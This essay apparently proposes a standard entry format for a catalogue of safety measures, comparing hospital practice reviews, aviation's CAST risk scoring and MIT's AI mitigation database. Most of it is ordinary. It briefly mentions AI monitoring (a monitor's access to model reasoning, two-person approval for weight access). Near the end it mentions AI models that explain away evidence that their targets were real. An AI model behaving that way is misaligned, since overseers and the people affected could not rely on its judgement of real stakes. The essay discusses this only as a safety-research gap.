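The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, has reviewed the evidence on hospital safety practices in four editions of *Making Healthcare Safer* since 2001. The second, Shekelle, Wachter and colleagues' *Making Health Care Safer II* (2013), runs to 945 pages. For the fourth, an expert panel helped narrow 326 possible practices to 26 topics, according to ECRI's *Advancing Evidence-Based Patient Safety*. In *Making Healthcare Safer IV* (2024), Bass, Shekelle and colleagues report the panel's verdicts on the first 13.

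Reviewers first grade the strength of the evidence, meaning how confident they are in a finding. The third edition, *Making healthcare safer III*, based its grades on a widely used system called GRADE. Under GRADE, randomised trials start with a high grade and observational studies with a low one, and reviewers then lower the grade for problems such as bias, conflicting results or small samples. Each chapter's writers decided how good a study had to be to count, so the standard varied between chapters.

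In the fourth edition, a panel of 15 experts then votes on whether hospitals should adopt the practice, on a scale from "strongly encouraged" to "strongly discouraged". The top rating means the experts would choose a hospital with the practice over one without it for the "care of loved ones". They also consider cost, possible harm and how hard the practice is to introduce.

The two steps can lead to different conclusions. Bass and colleagues found moderate evidence that software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions reduces medication errors, but only low-strength evidence that it reduces harm to patients. Most of the panel still encouraged its use, while two members discouraged it. There was too little evidence to judge structured communication with families when a patient moves into or out of intensive care. Six members encouraged it, three discouraged it and six were neutral.

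The result of a vote like this depends on who is on the panel. This panel included Peter Pronovost, who led the Michigan project and co-wrote the 2013 edition, which strongly encouraged central-line checklists. It also included Mary Dixon-Woods, who studied why the English copy of that project achieved so little. The people who know a measure best have often helped to create it, so a catalogue should name its raters.

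The catalogue should also distinguish measures that have failed from those nobody has tested. The New York State Dental Association's *Lance's Corner* (2025) reprints the summary of the second year, in which a neutral vote could mean either that a member had no preference or that there was too little evidence to rate the practice, and a reader can't tell which.

### How aviation scores its measures

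The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions, tried to calculate how much each safety measure reduces the risk of death. It formed in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, and aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. An FAA analyst who took part describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007).

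CAST's teams went through well-documented accidents step by step, listed everything that had gone wrong and proposed measures against each problem. They proposed 298 measures for two of the deadliest kinds of accident, flying an intact aircraft into the ground and crashing on approach or landing. They scored these for effectiveness and asked whether each was affordable, workable and acceptable to the public, which left 13 projects.

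A permanent group of analysts then weighted past accidents by severity. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures severity in full planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a fifth of them counts as 0.2. The 65 accidents in those years total 13.9 planeloads. For each accident, the analysts estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk, and tracked how far airlines had adopted each project.

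Suppose one past crash killed everyone on board and another killed half. Weighted by the share of people killed, the crashes total 1.5. The analysts judge that a new cockpit warning would have had a 60 per cent chance of preventing the first and a 30 per cent chance of preventing the second. If every aircraft had the warning, it would therefore remove 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75, or half of the risk. If 40 per cent of aircraft have it, it has removed 20 per cent of the risk so far. This calculation resembles the benefit formula for checklists but omits the last term, the harm that the measure adds.

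The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too close to the ground. The alarm helped virtually eliminate such crashes among US passenger airlines, but pilots later reported voluntarily that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger and that crews were starting to take it less seriously. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) introduced two further measures to reduce the false alarms, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

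CAST estimated that its projects had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73 per cent by 2007. It put their cost at 540 million dollars over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than 670 million dollars a year. The 73 per cent figure comes from expert judgements about past accidents, so it is a calculated benefit, not an observed fall in deaths.

The FAA reports that the fatality risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every decade for five decades. The US risk in 2008 was about a third of the level that trend would have produced. That extra improvement is due to some mix of CAST's projects, other changes in the US, and chance. Chance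 matters a good deal with numbers this small, since a single crash that kills everyone on board adds as much risk as an average 20 months between 2000 and 2022.

A catalogue can record how well mitigations work when accidents are common, as they are on the roads. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, began evaluating vehicle safety technologies in 1975. By 2014 it had estimated the effectiveness of virtually every life-saving technology introduced in cars and light trucks between about 1960 and 2010. It could check these technologies against records of deaths because so many people die in vehicles with and without each feature.

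### What the AI lists contain

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes a public database at MIT of 831 mitigations from 13 documents. The mitigations are in four groups: governance and oversight, technical measures and security, day-to-day operations, and transparency. Each entry has an identifying number, a name and usually a description.

The database records mitigations that people have proposed. Almost half of the entries come from two documents, one by the US standards agency NIST and one by the British government. Ten come from a California bill that the governor vetoed. Many entries do not specify which risk they address, so a reader with a particular problem can't easily search for a solution. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their classification does not evaluate effectiveness or cost.

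That was still true in December 2025, five months after the first version. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025), which presents that version, promises a systematic review and recommends linking each mitigation to the risks it addresses. Both would help, but neither would provide an effect size unless somebody also collected measurements.

Some measurements already exist, such as Anthropic's comparison of a monitor with and without access to a model's reasoning. That result came from a single transcript, but it would still be useful in a catalogue that recorded this limitation.

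*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on how effective they expected 27 measures to be against four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical infrastructure and harm to democratic processes. Of the 303 people invited, 76 responded, only six of whom worked in industry. Reporting safety incidents had the most support, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. For independent audits before a model's release, the range was 62 to 87 per cent.

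Even if 91 per cent of experts agree that a measure reduces a risk, they may all think it reduces the risk only slightly. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This amounts to setting compliance at 100 per cent in the benefit formula, an assumption that would have made the surgical checklist look excellent.

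The survey also provides little evidence about two-person rules, because it groups them in a single item with board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards and internal audit teams. Between 59 and 79 per cent of the experts thought this package would work, but their answers don't show what they thought of requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights.

### The entry format

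An entry needs nine fields to be useful outside its own industry. It starts with the failure mode, because readers will search for it, and the mechanism, which helps them judge whether the measure could work elsewhere. It then gives the size of the effect, with its range of uncertainty, and the design of the studies behind it. Compliance data should come from observation where possible.

Enthusiastic accounts tend to leave out the other four fields: the harm the measure adds, other changes introduced with it, failed attempts to copy it, and the date of the last review. The table shows possible entries for four of the best-known rules.

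| Field | Two-person cockpit rule | Central-line checklist | Surgical checklist | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A pilot alone in the cockpit collapses or means harm | Staff skip a step or leave a line in too long, and the patient gets an infection | The team misses a step or someone keeps a concern quiet | A nurse prepares the wrong drug or dose |
| Mechanism | An attendant can open the door and call the other pilot; their presence may deter | A nurse watches each step and can stop the doctor | The team confirms items aloud at three pauses | A second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first answer |
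| Effect and range | Never measured | Infections 66% lower after 16 to 18 months (50 to 77%), including any existing trend | Deaths 47% lower in the first study (roughly 18 to 65%); odds of death 9% lower in Ontario (20% lower to 3% higher) | In a simulation, pairs caught 78% of errors and single nurses 66%; no reliable figure for harm to patients |
| Study design | Incident reports, an opinion survey and rough calculations | Before-and-after study of 103 units without a comparison group | Mostly before-and-after studies; one stepped-wedge trial with five clusters | Simulation trial with 82 nurses |
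| Compliance | Unknown | Not measured in Michigan; 2 of 17 English units consistently used the list at the bedside | At least 98% reported in Ontario; about a quarter of prompts done in North American recordings | In Sydney, 94% of required checks done but only 1% independent |
| Added harm | Possible distraction, accidental touch of a switch or intruder; no known incidents | Takes up a nurse's time at each insertion | Takes a few minutes; a ticked list can give false reassurance | 6.4 minutes of a second nurse's time; the first nurse may take less care |
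| What came with it | Locked doors, autopilots and medical checks | Antiseptic, stocked carts, monthly infection counts and managers' support | Local leaders, training and better timing of antibiotics | A written policy explaining each step |
| Failed copies | LAM Mozambique had the rule in 2013, but apparently nobody replaced the absent pilot | England: infections fell no faster after training than before | Ontario: no clear benefit | Sydney: required checks made no detectable difference |
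| Last reviewed | December 2026; EASA reinstated the rule in May 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026; simulation trial published in March 2026 |

The later rows of the table suggest that a hospital that already has the supplies and good habits should expect much less from the central-line checklist than the recorded effect. Without those rows, the checklist would look like the obvious one to copy. "Never measured" in the first column does not mean that the mitigation had no effect.

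An AI company planning to require two people to approve access to model weights could start with the last column. The compliance figures show that a second person can take part almost every time without checking anything independently. The company might therefore have the second person look up what the task requires before reading the first person's request.

### Why every entry needs a date

EASA has changed its position on the two-person cockpit rule twice since 2015. An undated catalogue entry written in 2015 would have misled an airline in 2020, and one written in 2020 would mislead an airline today.

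The rule's main purpose also changed, from stopping deliberate crashes to dealing with incapacitated pilots. A catalogue should therefore keep its old versions and give the reason for each change. Otherwise, a reader might assume that EASA reinstated the rule because someone had proved it worked, when the main new evidence was one incident on a Lufthansa flight in 2024.

Medical ratings go out of date too. AHRQ's 2013 edition included surgical checklists in its list of strongly encouraged practices a year before the Ontario study appeared. Bass and colleagues reprinted that list in 2024, but the surgical checklist was not among the 13 topics they reviewed. They also report that the COVID-19 pandemic undid some of the progress against central-line infections, so a real improvement may not last.

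It would be better to review an entry whenever a large study appears, a serious incident occurs or a regulator changes its position than to rely on a fixed schedule, which would be easy to run but wouldn't match when new evidence arrives. There should still be a fixed limit of perhaps two years between reviews, in case nobody notices one of these events. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) similarly calls for constant review of the data and methods in aviation as well as the risks.

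### Objections to a catalogue

A catalogue built from published studies will make safety measures look better than they are, because organisations are more likely to publish their successes. Even careful reviewers can leave out a measure that lacks evidence. Bass and colleagues looked for ways to make telehealth appointments safer but found no studies of whether they worked, so they left the topic out of the panel's vote.

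The best remedy is to list a measure when an organisation introduces it, before anyone knows the result, and to keep the entry even if the result is disappointing or never arrives. NHTSA came close to this by evaluating nearly every technology, whether or not it looked promising. AI companies might be reluctant to publish their failures, but they could discuss them in confidence, as CAST's members do with their problems. Nobody in CAST may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. This encourages openness within the group, but outsiders cannot check the results.

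A table may also leave out the context that made a measure work. AHRQ's panel pointed out this problem with prescribing software, where one label covers many different products, used in different hospitals with different record systems. A catalogue can reduce the problem by splitting such entries and recording what came with each measure, but a full description soon becomes too long to consult. Bass and colleagues therefore give a short summary of each topic with a link to the full review. The summary can help a reader choose which measures to investigate, but it isn't enough to decide whether to adopt one.

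Some measures are much easier to list than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concedes that its approach "naturally privileges observable actions". The database has 127 entries on testing and auditing but only nine on aligning models with human values. Saeri and colleagues could not fit "safety culture" into any category. Companies that choose measures from such a list may end up with many audits and employees who are afraid to report bad news.

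CAST avoided part of this problem by starting with the deadliest kinds of accident and then looking for measures against them. A catalogue organised by failure would have gaps wherever nobody has found a good measure, which could guide research. Safety culture would still be hard to describe in an entry of its own, but it can appear under "what came with it", as the managers' support does for the Michigan nurses.

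The hardest objection to answer is that a catalogue helps little with a failure nobody has seen before. But a new hazard may contain an old failure, as the open internet connection did. If the catalogue described failures in general terms instead of sorting them by industry, an engineer could find the similar cases from aviation.

That would not have helped with the models' habit of explaining away evidence that their targets were real. Pilots and nurses have no comparable problem, and the closest entries might have suggested only clearer instructions and a second observer. For such failures, developers have to rely on hazard analysis, experiments and early warnings from minor incidents. CAST also began to study such warnings once it had dealt with the most common causes of crashes. A catalogue should warn readers that it may not cover every risk.
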